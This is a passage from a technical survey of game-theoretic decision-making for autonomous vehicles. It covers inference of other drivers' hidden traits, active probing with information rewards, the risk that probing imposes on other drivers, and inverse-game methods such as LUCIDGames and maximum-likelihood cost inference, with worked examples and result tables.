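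Later work treats more of the driver's objective as unknown. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) models both the angle and the weights in the driver's own reward as hidden parameters.

### Roles and depth of reasoning

A driver with ordinary preferences can also surprise the planner. In a leader-follower game, T with the same costs holds if it thinks it leads, but yields if it thinks it follows and M goes. The forced-merge controller treats these roles as uncertain and estimates them from the other vehicles' observed paths. It then predicts where those vehicles will go and looks for a merge that meets a probabilistic safety requirement. The Bayes update works as before, with "leader" and "follower" in place of the two types. The planner still needs the driver's cost function to work out what a leader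 or a follower would do.

The level-k model describes drivers who reason only a few steps ahead. According to *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), a level-0 player follows some simple non-strategic rule. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and responds as well as possible, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on. Suppose that level-0 drivers in the original merge example carry on regardless, so M goes and T holds. The cost table then gives the higher levels:

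| Level | M | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Holds |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Goes | Holds |

If M and T are both level 2, M goes, T holds, and each incurs a cost of 10, even though both have the right cost table. If both are level 1, each makes way for the other. According to the 2019 paper, a planner with a fixed level k may do badly against a driver who is not at level k − 1, so the planner has to estimate the driver's level.

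A T that holds its speed is therefore open to several explanations, and each method fixes the ones it does not estimate:

| Hidden trait | Why T might hold when M goes | What the planner must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | Yielding costs T 12 | The form of T's payoff and how aggressiveness changes it |
| SVO | Yielding costs T 12 and its angle is below 12.5° | Both cars' reward functions |
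| Role | T thinks it goes first | T's cost function |
| Level | T expects M to wait | T's cost function and the level-0 rule |

The explanations call for different actions. A T that expects M to wait may yield once M has clearly committed, but an aggressive T will not. A method that estimates only one trait will attribute all of the driver's behaviour to that trait.

All of these methods also require knowing what the driver is trying to do. Zhu and colleagues' planner, for example, assumes that each surrounding driver will stay in lane, and its driver model treats the driver's desired speed and following distance as known. If T is slowing down to leave at the next exit, the planner may count this as evidence of a cautious driver.

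### What a reaction is worth

If watching gives M no evidence, M can edge forward and see what T does. Control engineers call this dual control, because each action both moves the vehicle and gathers information. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, an influential 2018 paper by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, applies this idea to driving. It extends their earlier work on influencing drivers, since a planner that can predict how its actions will affect a person can also choose actions whose effects will reveal something about that person.

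In the merge example with p = 0.5, learning T's type for certain would lower M's average cost by 1.5. With the noisy accelerations from the Bayes example, one observation lowers it by about 0.85, from 4 to about 3.15. M should therefore probe if the delay and risk of doing so add less than 0.85 to its cost, provided it can still back out afterwards. A second observation saves only about 0.3 more, so further probing soon stops being worthwhile.

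Many planners use a simpler measure that rewards any reduction in uncertainty. Usually this is mutual information, the average amount by which an observation reduces the entropy, or spread, of a belief. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, proved that mutual information is a special case of a more general measure, which accounts for the order in which an agent acts, observes and learns. Such rewards count information even when it could not change the decision. For example, reducing p from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the entropy of M's belief, but M would go in either case.

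*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) adds a reward for lower entropy to a level-k planner. The planner estimates each driver's level and how reliably the driver picks the best action, then samples possible sequences of actions and reactions a few moves deep. The ego vehicle can move half a metre towards the next lane to signal its intention without committing to it.

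Dai and colleagues first tested the estimates on simulated drivers who actually reasoned at level 1 or 2. The planner assigned a probability above one half to the correct level in 85–87.5% of runs with one such driver, compared with about 81% without the information reward. Guessing between the two levels would have been right about half the time.

They then had the ego vehicle change lanes before reaching a stopped car. The other drivers did not reason in levels. They followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and in half of the tests they would yield to a car that came close. Dai and colleagues compared the planner with a version that had no information reward and with NNMPC, which predicts the other cars with a neural network and plans around them. They ran each planner 50 times in each kind of traffic:

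| Cars in the target lane | With information reward: collisions, time to merge | Without it | NNMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 5.5 s | 6%, 7.0 s | 0%, 20.1 s |
| 2 | 4%, 7.5 s | 12%, 9.0 s | 2%, 24.7 s |
| 6 | 8%, 10.2 s | 12%, 12.6 s | 4%, 31.5 s |

Probing with the information reward made the game planner both faster and safer, with 7 collisions in 150 runs instead of 15. This is encouraging, but there were too few runs to be conclusive. NNMPC took fewer risks than the game planner and had only 3 collisions, mostly because it waited, but with six cars it ran out of time or road in 16% of runs.

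### Probing that comes out of the plan

Zhu and colleagues' controller has no separate reward for information. It plans over a scenario tree, in which the future splits according to how the other drivers might react, and it works as follows:

1. Start from the present positions and the current belief about each driver.
2. Sample a few possible reactions for each of the first two time steps, and give each its own branch.
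3. On each branch, use Bayes' rule to compute what the planner would believe after seeing that reaction.
4. Use those beliefs to work out how probable each branch is.
5. Choose the ego vehicle's actions on all the branches together, to minimise the average cost.

A small acceleration at the start may cause cautious and aggressive drivers to react differently. If so, the ego vehicle can plan a suitable response to each reaction, and the best plan includes the acceleration if the benefit of these responses outweighs the drawbacks of accelerating. Information therefore has value in the plan only to the extent that it leads to better decisions.

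The controller also chooses lanes and whether to pass ahead of, behind or to one side of each car. Many such yes-or-no decisions make the search very slow. In the highway tests, each problem had 819 integer variables. Zhu and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict the best decisions. It represents the problem as a graph of variables and constraints. The solver accepts predictions to which the neural network gives a probability of at least 95%, and works out the rest. This settled 76.3% of the decisions, of which 99.95% were correct, and made the solver 2.5 times faster on average. Most solutions still took 0.3–0.65 seconds, too long for a controller that has to replan every 0.2 seconds.

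In a simulated ramp merge, the ego vehicle began with a neutral belief about the other driver and accelerated after 0.8 seconds to see how that driver would respond. The driver yielded, the belief settled on "cautious", and the ego vehicle merged ahead without braking. In a simulated roundabout, the ego vehicle tested a driver blocking its exit, then left if the driver was cautious or drove another lap if the driver was aggressive.

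These examples show that probing can arise without a programmed rule, but they do not show how much it helps, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare the controller with one that does not probe. The other drivers also followed the planner's model of them. In that model, even an aggressive driver adjusts to a normal gap once the ego vehicle is in the lane ahead, which makes cutting in less dangerous than it might be on a road. The tree's 31 nodes cover only four possible futures, with two reactions at each branching step, whereas five drivers who can each be one of two types can combine in 32 ways.

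### A margin that depends on what the planner knows

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, take the opposite approach and reward information directly, but with a reward that shrinks as the planner learns. Their controller represents the other driver's aggressiveness as a single number and tracks it with a Kalman filter, which maintains a best estimate and a variance P. They define clarity as

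β = 1 / (1 + P).

If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity, β, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Ambiguity is 1 − β. The controller minimises J + λΨ, where J is the driving cost, including penalties for weak safety margins, Ψ is the average ambiguity predicted over the plan, and λ is the weight on ambiguity.

Clarity also determines how much safety the controller asks for. It considers the worst 5% of predicted outcomes and requires their average safety margin to be at least

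h_safe + κP,

where h_safe is a basic margin and κ is a positive constant. A car that knows little about the other driver must therefore stay further away, and it may come closer as it learns. The requirement is soft, so the controller can violate it at a price.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of probing, and the argument is short. Let U* be the plan the controller chooses and U₀ the plan it would choose if it ignored information. Since U* minimises the combined cost,

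J(U*) + λΨ(U*) ≤ J(U₀) + λΨ(U₀),

and therefore

J(U*) − J(U₀) ≤ λ[Ψ(U₀) − Ψ(U*)].

The average ambiguity cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed its present value because the model assumes that the driver's trait is fixed and that the variance never grows. The extra driving cost is therefore at most λ(1 − β), plus any solver error. Excluding that error, the limit is 0.5λ when the variance is 1 and 0.2λ when it is 0.25. The controller gradually stops probing as the variance falls, without a separate stopping rule. A second theorem limits the total loss compared with a controller that knows the driver's trait. If ambiguity and solver error accumulate slowly enough, the average loss per step tends to zero.

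That theorem requires the variance to measure the planner's error accurately, which is doubtful for an unusual driver. The variance in a Kalman filter depends on the assumed noise and the predicted motion, not on how well the driver's behaviour fits the model. If a driver is distracted instead of cautious or aggressive, clarity can still rise, and the controller will then relax its margin around a driver it has modelled wrongly.

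Wang and colleagues compared the controller with four others, which they adapted to the same simulator. D-MPPI and ID-SMPC also account for what they will learn. AIG-MPC, the 2018 method of Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, probes but keeps a fixed safety margin. RA-MPPI guards against the worst outcomes without modelling the driver's trait. They ran each method 500 times in each setting, with one other car.

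| Controller | Merge: success, collisions, time | Crossing: success, collisions, time |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity-aware | 94.6%, 1.2%, 5.97 s | 93.2%, 1.4%, 7.45 s |
| D-MPPI | 92.6%, 1.4%, 5.50 s | 91.6%, 1.6%, 6.48 s |
| ID-SMPC | 91.4%, 1.6%, 5.73 s | 90.4%, 1.6%, 8.65 s |
| AIG-MPC | 86.6%, 3.0%, 5.72 s | 84.4%, 3.2%, 7.14 s |
| RA-MPPI | 85.6%, 3.2%, 6.06 s | 82.6%, 3.8%, 7.80 s |

The clarity-aware controller had the best success and collision rates in both settings, but in each setting it had only one fewer collision than D-MPPI in 500 runs. D-MPPI was also faster. The clarity-aware controller's large lead over AIG-MPC is hard to interpret, because AIG-MPC used very little acceleration or braking and had slightly lower average clarity than RA-MPPI, which does not probe. AIG-MPC, as adapted here, may have done little probing. The clarity-aware controller took an average of 0.32 seconds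 to solve the merge and 0.65 seconds to solve the crossing, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, so it is not yet fast enough for a real car.

### Risk to people who did not agree to it

When an autonomous car edges towards a driver to see how they respond, it is experimenting on that driver without their consent. The driver bears some of the risk of a test that helps the autonomous car merge more quickly.

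One reply is that every way of driving imposes risk on others. Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that everyday driving constantly redistributes risk among road users and that "hitting the brakes" does not settle how to share it. Hesitating can also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of cases, often because it did something they did not expect. But drivers may also not expect a car to nudge sideways to test them.

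Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of people in Germany how automated cars should behave in traffic situations. Participants' answers differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept risk themselves to benefit other road users. This supports the view that people will accept some deliberate risk-taking by automated cars. It supports probing less strongly, because a probing car exposes someone else to risk for its own passengers' benefit.

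The methods limit the risk in several ways. A turn signal or a half-metre shift can prompt a reaction before the car has committed itself. Zhu and colleagues' controller penalises unsafe distances heavily on every branch of its tree, and the clarity-aware controller keeps further away while it is uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of that adjustable margin by removing parts of their controller, in 2,880 runs with different drivers and levels of sensor noise:

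| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing, no adjustable margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probing and adjustable margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The adjustable margin removed more than half of the collisions that occurred with probing alone, but the version that did not probe collided least. In these simulations, the full controller saved 2.3 seconds per encounter and succeeded more often than that version, but had 4 more collisions per 1,000 runs. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how severe the collisions are, which the collision rates do not measure.

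Wang and colleagues' bound does not answer the objection either, because J includes the ego vehicle's delay, effort and safety penalties but not the other driver's delay or discomfort. The objective that Zhu and colleagues' controller minimises also leaves these out. In the merge example, omitting T's costs changes the decision. At p = 0.5, one noisy observation saves M 0.85 on average. If M simply waits, T drives on at no cost. If M probes, T sometimes brakes to let M in, sometimes brakes only for M to back out, and is occasionally misjudged by M. With the costs in the table, T's cost from probing averages about 1.57, nearly twice what M saves.

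Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers could give an autonomous car a prosocial angle. At 45°, with both cars' costs on a common scale, M would weigh this probe's cost to T, 1.57, as heavily as its own costs and would not make the probe. It would still make a probe that revealed T's type for certain, because that would save M 1.5 and cost T 1.

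## Inferring cost functions from motion: LUCIDGames and maximum-likelihood inverse games

A planner that estimates a single trait must assume everything else about the driver in advance, including the lane and speed the driver wants. An inverse game can treat several of these as unknown at once. Solving it means searching for the cost functions whose equilibrium best matches the players' observed motion. This reverses the ordinary, or forward, game, in which the cost functions are given and used to predict how the players will move.

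Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh and colleagues used to learn a human driver's reward, typically explains one person's behaviour at a time. In traffic, a car's path also depends on what the other drivers want, so inverse-game methods estimate all the unknown cost functions together.

### Reading a weight from an arrival time

The crossing game is small enough to invert by hand. Both cars would like to arrive at 5 seconds, car 2 must arrive at least 2 seconds after car 1, and car 2's cost is w(t₂ − 5)². If the cars settle on the equilibrium with equal multipliers, car 2 arrives at

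t₂ = 5 + 2/(1 + w).

An observer who sees the arrival and wants the weight can rearrange this as

w = 2/(t₂ − 5) − 1.

An arrival at 5.5 seconds gives w = 3. An error of 0.1 seconds in the observer's timing changes that estimate to 4 or 2.3. For an arrival at 6 seconds, where w = 1, the same error changes it only to 1.2 or 0.8. It is therefore harder to measure w for a driver who gives up little time than for one who gives up a lot.

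The inferred value of w also depends on an assumption about how the cars choose between equilibria, because w affects the arrival times only through the rule of equal multipliers. If car 1 hurried through at 3.5 seconds for some other reason and car 2 followed at 5.5, the formula would still give w = 3. If car 1 is so early that the gap never matters, car 2 arrives at 5 seconds regardless of w, so the observer learns nothing about w.

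### One update of LUCIDGames

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester built *LUCIDGames* on their ALGAMES solver so that a car could estimate other drivers' objectives while driving among them. It models each driver's cost as a weighted sum of features of the motion. In the driving tests, the ego vehicle had to estimate three numbers for every other car: its desired speed, its desired position across the road (in effect, its lane), and the weight of its penalty for being close to others. They call this last weight aggressiveness, although a larger value makes a driver keep further away. The planner is given the rest of the cost function.

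The planner's belief about these numbers is Gaussian, so it consists of a mean for each number and a covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty. In the tests it started from a deliberately vague guess, with every mean at 1 and a variance of typically 25. Each update then goes as follows:

1. Widen the belief slightly, because a driver's objectives may drift.
2. Pick a few sample sets of weights, called sigma points. One is the mean, and the others lie in pairs on either side of it. Two other cars with three unknowns each need 13 points.
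3. For each sigma point, solve the game the cars faced one time step ago, and predict where they should be now.
4. Compare these predictions with where the cars actually are.
5. Move the mean towards the weights that predicted best, and reduce the covariance.

This procedure is an unscented Kalman filter. It suits the problem because it only has to run the game solver on each sample, without a formula for how the motion changes with the weights.

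Suppose the only unknown is the desired speed of car T. The planner believes it is 30 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 4, so it tries 26, 30 and 34. T is now doing 30, and the three games predict speeds of 29.8, 30 and 30.2 at the next step. The sensor, which has a standard error of 0.1, then reads 30.1. The filter divides the covariance between the weights and the predictions by the total variance of the predictions, including sensor noise. The result is called the gain:

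(4 × 0.2) / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

T is going 0.1 faster than the middle prediction, so the estimate of its desired speed rises by the gain, 16, times 0.1, to 31.6. The variance falls from 16 to 16 − 16² × 0.05 = 3.2, a standard deviation of 1.8. If all three games had predicted the same speed, the gain would have been zero and the observation would have left the estimate and its variance unchanged.

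The ego vehicle then solves one more game, treating the mean of its belief as the other vehicles' true objectives, and carries out the first step of the resulting plan.

### Ellipses from the same samples

A plan based only on the mean ignores how uncertain the planner is. LUCIDGames has an optional safeguard that reuses the sampled games. Each game predicts a path for every other car, and the planner fits an ellipse around each car's predicted paths, for example one meant to cover 95% of the possibilities. The ego vehicle must stay out of these ellipses. The more the samples disagree, the larger the ellipses are and the more cautious the ego vehicle has to be. The filter has already solved the games, so the safeguard adds almost no computing time.

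In one simulation, an obstacle blocked a lane, and the ego vehicle and another car both had to get round it. At first, the other car cut in on some of the sampled paths and yielded on others. The ellipses covered both outcomes, so the ego vehicle slowed down. Once it was clear from the other car's motion that it would yield, the ellipses shrank, and the ego vehicle sped up and passed first. Without the ellipses, the ego vehicle did not slow down. The ellipses are rather conservative here, since an ellipse around two separate outcomes also rules out the space between them, where the other car was unlikely to be.

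### How fast the estimates improved

The advertised update rate for LUCIDGames is 40 times a second with three cars. The measured averages were 132 updates a second with two cars, 38 with three and 11 with four, on a 16-core processor that solved the sampled games in parallel. With three cars, the average update took 26 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 38 milliseconds, so some updates must have taken much longer. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that a car could replan quickly and update its estimates less often.

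LUCIDGames was tested on overtaking, ramp merging and obstacle avoidance, with random starting positions and objectives. Over 50 simulations, the median error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100 within 12 seconds of driving, and the median error in desired lane fell by a factor of 20. The median error in aggressiveness only halved, because the penalty for closeness is zero until the cars are near one another.

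Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that being unable to estimate a weight hardly matters in practice while it has no effect on the motion, because it can't spoil the prediction, and that the planner can estimate the weight once the cars are close enough for it to matter. This is a good defence of the predictions, but it is less reassuring when a car is merging, because the car has to decide whether to enter a gap before it has had much chance to learn how the driver behind will react.

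The planner's three-second forecasts were initially wrong by about 4 metres, but after about a second their error was close to that of an "oracle" planner given the true objectives. A game planner that kept its initial guess of the objectives did not improve.

A constant-speed forecast did nearly as well as LUCIDGames in the overtaking test, as one would expect on a straight motorway. In the obstacle test, the forecast's error was about twice that of LUCIDGames for much of the run, and in the merge it was clearly worse until the cars had settled into their lanes. The constant-speed forecast is a fair baseline, because an earlier study of recorded highway driving had found it more accurate than several learned and rule-based models.

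The method removes the assumption of known objectives for the ego vehicle but keeps it for the other drivers. It treats them as "ideal" players who know every car's true cost function, including the ego vehicle's, and who play the corresponding Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the ego vehicle would have to "estimate the estimates" that the others had formed about it. The method still worked well in simulations where the other cars had only noisy estimates of one another's objectives and of the ego vehicle's, which is some evidence that the assumption need not hold exactly. But the simulated drivers solved the same kind of game, with the same three traits, that the planner used to explain their behavior. That model doesn't represent drivers with other aims, such as finding a house number.

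### Equilibrium conditions as constraints

LUCIDGames adjusts its belief one observation at a time and needs to see where every car is. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, fit a whole stretch of motion together, from measurements that may be noisy and incomplete. Their method uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the explanation that makes the data most probable. In their notation, y stands for the measurements, x and u for the cars' true states and controls, and θ for the unknown cost weights. The problem is to

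maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u,

subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with weights θ.

If the measurement errors are Gaussian with equal variance, maximum-likelihood estimation amounts to finding the equilibrium whose path is closest to the data in the least-squares sense. To require that the path be an equilibrium, Peters and colleagues write out the necessary conditions for one, the stacked KKT conditions, and give them to a standard optimisation program as constraints on the fit. The program therefore doesn't have to solve the forward game separately for each guess at the weights.

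Earlier methods inserted the measured motion into the equilibrium conditions and chose the cost weights that came closest to satisfying those conditions. When the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, this problem is easy to solve and has no spurious local minima. But these methods require a complete record of states and controls, and an observer cannot see how hard another driver is pressing the pedal. They also treat measurement errors as part of the driving.

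The crossing game shows how the two methods differ. Suppose w is 3 and the cars arrive at 3.5 and 5.5 seconds, but the observer records 3.6 and 5.4. The condition for equal multipliers is 5 − t₁ = w(t₂ − 5). Inserting the recorded times gives 1.4 = 0.4w, so w = 3.5. But the recorded gap is only 1.8 seconds, which the rules of the game do not allow. The maximum-likelihood method finds the nearest pair of times that could be an equilibrium, 3.5 and 5.5, and recovers w = 3. It can correct errors only if they make the recorded times inconsistent with the game. If the observer had recorded both cars 0.1 seconds late, both methods would have given w ≈ 2.3.

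The main drawback is that the combined problem is nonconvex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with two vehicles. Each vehicle's cost has five weights, which apply to its distance from its goal at the end, its closeness to the other vehicle, its speed, its turning and its acceleration. The paper also applies the method to five cars on a motorway. In repeated simulations with noisy, partial measurements, the method recovered the objectives more reliably than the earlier approach and predicted the cars' paths more accurately. The data came from simulated players in equilibrium, with costs of the form the method assumes, so these tests show how well it handles poor measurements but not how well it works when people behave differently from the model.

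The 2021 version worked only on encounters that were already over, and *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) extended it to encounters still in progress. The estimated trajectory runs from the recent past into the future. Measurements constrain only the past part, but the equilibrium conditions apply to all of it. Including the future matters because a driver's last second of motion is usually part of a longer manoeuvre. A car that has begun to drift left may be making little progress by doing so, and the drift makes sense only as part of a plan to do something next, such as pass a lorry. The future part of the trajectory also serves as the planner's prediction.

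### Differentiating an equilibrium

These two methods do not handle inequality constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars or the edge of the road, when they infer objectives. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, by Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, presents a method that does. It still looks for the maximum-likelihood θ, but uses a game solver to find the equilibrium for each guess. It then computes how a small change in θ would shift that equilibrium, and adjusts θ in the direction that improves the match with the data.

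Let z* be the solution of the game, meaning all the cars' plans and multipliers together, and let F(z*, θ) = 0 be the conditions it satisfies. If θ changes slightly, z* must change too, in such a way that F stays at zero. Differentiating F(z*(θ), θ) = 0 gives

∇_z F · ∇_θ z* + ∇_θ F = 0,

and therefore

∇_θ z* = −(∇_z F)⁻¹ ∇_θ F.

This is called implicit differentiation, because it yields the slope of the solution without a formula for the solution itself.

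In the crossing game, the condition for car 2's arrival is F = w(t₂ − 5) − (7 − t₂) = 0. The slope of F is 1 + w with respect to t₂ and t₂ − 5 with respect to w, so

dt₂/dw = −(t₂ − 5)/(1 + w).

Suppose the planner's estimate is w = 1, which predicts an arrival at 6 seconds, but the data indicate 5.5. At w = 1 the slope is −0.5, so the squared error, (t₂ − 5.5)², changes at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5 as w rises. The planner therefore raises w to reduce the error. A step of size 1 takes the estimate to 1.5 and the prediction to 5.8. The next step is smaller and takes the estimate to about 1.7, and later steps approach 3.

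A small enough change in θ does not normally alter which inequality constraints are tight. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora therefore set the slope to zero for every quantity at its limit and apply the formula to the rest. The slope is undefined when a constraint is tight and its multiplier is also zero, but this did not happen in 100 simulations of a simple two-player game.

On the road, the planner would keep the last second of measurements and start from its previous estimate of θ. At each time step, it would adjust θ up to 30 times, solve the game with the new estimate, and carry out the first step of the ego vehicle's plan.

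### Merging among six strangers

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora tested the method on a crowded ramp merge. The ego vehicle did not know the other cars' preferred speeds or lanes, and it could measure their positions and headings but not their speeds. They ran 100 simulations each with three, five and seven cars, and compared the method with three other planners. The first used the 2021 method of Peters and colleagues to estimate the objectives. The second played the game on the fixed assumption that each driver wanted to keep their initial speed and lane. The third did not use a game and predicted that the other cars would move at constant speed.

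| Planner | Collisions with 3, 5 and 7 cars | Error in objectives, 7 cars | Forecast error, 7 cars | Computing time, 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated equilibrium | 0, 0, 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 m | 0.68 s |
| 2021 method | 0, 1, 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 m | 0.63 s |
| Game with a fixed guess | 0, 5, 8 | 2.44 | 8.18 m | 0.03 s |
| Constant-speed forecast | 28, 44, 43 | – | 3.07 m | 0.03 s |

Estimating the objectives reduced the game planner's forecast error to about a quarter of its previous level. That alone did not make the seven-car merge much safer, since the 2021 method had 7 collisions and the fixed guess had 8. The method that also accounted for the constraints while estimating had one collision.

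The planner that used a fixed guess of the other cars' objectives forecast their motion much less accurately than the constant-speed planner, but it collided far less often. The constant-speed planner failed to find any feasible plan 848 times in the seven-car runs, another instance of the frozen robot problem. So a game-theoretic planner with the wrong costs can still do better than a planner that forecasts more accurately but ignores interaction, at least when the other cars are playing a game. They were in this case, because the simulation generated their behaviour by solving a game with the true objectives, which only the ego vehicle didn't know.

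With three cars, the method took 0.08 seconds per 0.1-second time step, fast enough to run in real time, but with seven cars it was too slow. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora then trained a small neural network to estimate the objectives from recent measurements and used its estimate as the method's starting point. This reduced computing time in the seven-car merge by more than 60%, with little loss in performance.

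The method also ran on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which had to follow another Jackal and then a walking person without knowing where either was going. It inferred their goals and followed both without a collision, taking an average of 0.035 seconds to plan. The test shows that the computation works with real sensors and a real person. But it was much easier than a motorway merge, because the robot's top speed was 0.8 metres per second and it only had to infer a destination.

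### Timetables and reactions

All of these methods assume open-loop strategies, in which each driver follows a timetable fixed in advance. If the drivers instead use feedback strategies and expect each other to react, the same motion can imply different objectives. In the crossing game, if car 2 follows a rule of staying 2 seconds behind car 1, the cars arrive at 5 and 7 seconds. An observer who assumes timetables and equal multipliers computes w = 2/2 − 1 = 0 and concludes that car 2 does not mind waiting. But car 2 may strongly dislike waiting and have arrived later because car 1 took advantage of its rule.

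Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, developed a method for this case that solves the forward game with iLQGames. An exact gradient would account for how the solver's approximation of the game changes with the weights, but Li and colleagues treat the approximation as fixed. In their tests, the mismatch between predicted and measured motion still fell steadily on average.

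Li and colleagues simulated a car guiding a second car into a particular lane. The observer could not measure either car's speed and lost sight of both for 9 of the 40 time steps. From these data, the method recovered cost functions that predicted the cars' motion better than the 2021 open-loop method did, including from starting positions that were not in the data. The simulated cars were playing a feedback equilibrium, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by assuming open-loop play when drivers react to each other, but not which assumption suits human drivers better. So far the method works only on recorded data, and they leave its use by a car during an encounter to future work.

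### Different weights, same motion

In the seven-car merges, the 2021 method's estimates of the objectives were about four times as far from the truth as the newer method's, but its forecasts were only 6% worse. Quite different objectives can evidently lead to very similar driving. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive constant never changes that player's best responses, so in an ordinary Nash game only the ratios between weights can be recovered, and sometimes even those can't be.

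Li and colleagues prove this with a small example. Two players push a number x towards zero over two steps, and each step changes x by the sum of their pushes, u₁ + u₂. Player 1's cost at each step is ½(Q₁x² + u₁²) and player 2's is ½(Q₂x² + 2u₂²), with a final penalty for the remaining distance. Weights (Q₁, Q₂) of (1, 1) and of (½, 2) produce exactly the same sequence of x from every starting point. At the last step, for example, the players together remove 60% of the remaining distance in both cases. Player 1 removes 40% and player 2 removes 20% with the first weights, and these shares are reversed with the second.

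An observer who could see each player's push separately could tell the two cases apart. This is usually possible with cars, since each has its own position and speed, so this particular ambiguity is less worrying in traffic than for two people carrying a table.

More general results exist for linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, first estimate each player's feedback rule from repeated trajectories. Once the rules are available, the equilibrium conditions for player i turn into linear equations in that player's cost weights,

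Mᵢθᵢ = 0,

where the matrix Mᵢ contains only quantities the observer has. If θᵢ has p entries and Mᵢ has rank p − 1, every solution is a multiple of a single vector, and the weights are unique up to scale.

The rank can be this high only if each player's controls act directly on every variable that describes the system. In the simulated example of Günther and colleagues, both players control both variables, and the method reproduces their average path to within about 0.2% from 20 trajectories. In traffic, the variables include the positions of other cars, which a driver's controls do not act on directly. The guarantee therefore does not cover ordinary driving, although this does not prove that any particular driver's weights are ambiguous.

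Letting the weights vary over time makes the problem harder, but a driver's priorities may change, from avoiding a collision while another car is close to getting on with the journey afterwards. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, describe all the time-varying weights that would produce a given equilibrium. There are always fewer equations than unknowns. In their example with three players and three variables, each player has 13 unknown entries at every time step and four equations to determine them. Their algorithm picks one solution from the set. In 100 random games, the solutions it picked reproduced the players' behaviour almost exactly, but they did not reveal what the players wanted.

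### One encounter is very little data

Both results start from the players' feedback rules, which an observer has to estimate by watching the same players repeatedly. Ren and Kamgarpour prove that if the errors are small, the error in the recovered weights is proportional to the error in the estimated rules. To halve the error in the weights, an observer needs about four times as many demonstrations.

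In a simulation of three cars at a crossing without traffic lights, the costs recovered from 100 demonstrations closely reproduced the cars' paths. With 20 demonstrations, the average path error was nearly five times as large and the original manoeuvres were visibly distorted. A car on the road usually meets a particular driver only once, so it has one demonstration to learn from. LUCIDGames and the maximum-likelihood planners can work from a single encounter because they estimate only two or three numbers for each driver and assume the rest of the cost function is known.

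### Costs in a new situation

A planner's choice of weights matters because weights that produce the same motion in one situation can produce different motions in another. For example, the merge drivers with yielding costs of 2 and 9 behave identically until the cost of yielding rises.

In *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) study one such change, in which a planner uses costs inferred from one vehicle with another that handles differently. They prove that the resulting loss grows in proportion to the errors in the costs and in the vehicle model when both errors are small. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, so the theorem is more informative about how the loss scales than about how large it is. In a simulated crossing with three vehicles, the median loss grew roughly in proportion to the error up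 to 0.075 and much faster after that. At an error of 0.1, the vehicles' paths no longer resembled the original ones.

They also ran three JetBots, small two-wheeled robots, using costs recovered from an equilibrium computed for the laboratory floor. The robots roughly followed the expected paths on paper and fabric surfaces, with average losses of 2.5 and 6.1, compared with 0.8 on the original floor. On a wet floor, their wheels slipped and they did not move. The researchers chose the robots' true costs and gave the algorithm the exact equilibrium policy, so the experiment tested whether recovered costs could be reused on other surfaces, not whether unknown costs could be inferred from observed motion.

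### A wish or a constraint

The theorem about transfer covers only games without hard constraints. With constraints, there is a further ambiguity. When a car turns sharply, the driver may want to go that way or may be avoiding a collision. Ren and Kamgarpour show that in a linear-quadratic game with linear constraints, an observer of the equilibrium first recovers only a combined term,

l̄ = l + λc,

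where l contains the driver's own goal, c describes the constraint and λ is its multiplier. To separate the two, the observer has to know the constraint and work out λ. Their algorithm does so by using the rule that λ must be zero whenever there is room to spare. In 100 random games with three players, the costs and multipliers it found closely reproduced the players' paths.

But several values of λ and several sets of weights may satisfy the conditions, and the algorithm chooses one of each. Ren and Kamgarpour leave it to future work to determine when the answer is unique. They also cannot bound the error in λ, a related problem, so they do not extend the transfer theorem to games with constraints.

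In the crossing game, suppose car 2 arrives at 5.5 seconds, exactly 2 seconds behind car 1. Its driver may have wanted to arrive at 5 and been held up by the gap, in which case λ is positive. Or the driver may have wanted to arrive at 5.5, in which case λ is zero. A single arrival fits both explanations equally well. If car 1 then turns off before the crossing, car 2 will speed up only if its driver wanted to arrive at 5.

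## Planning for several possible objectives at once

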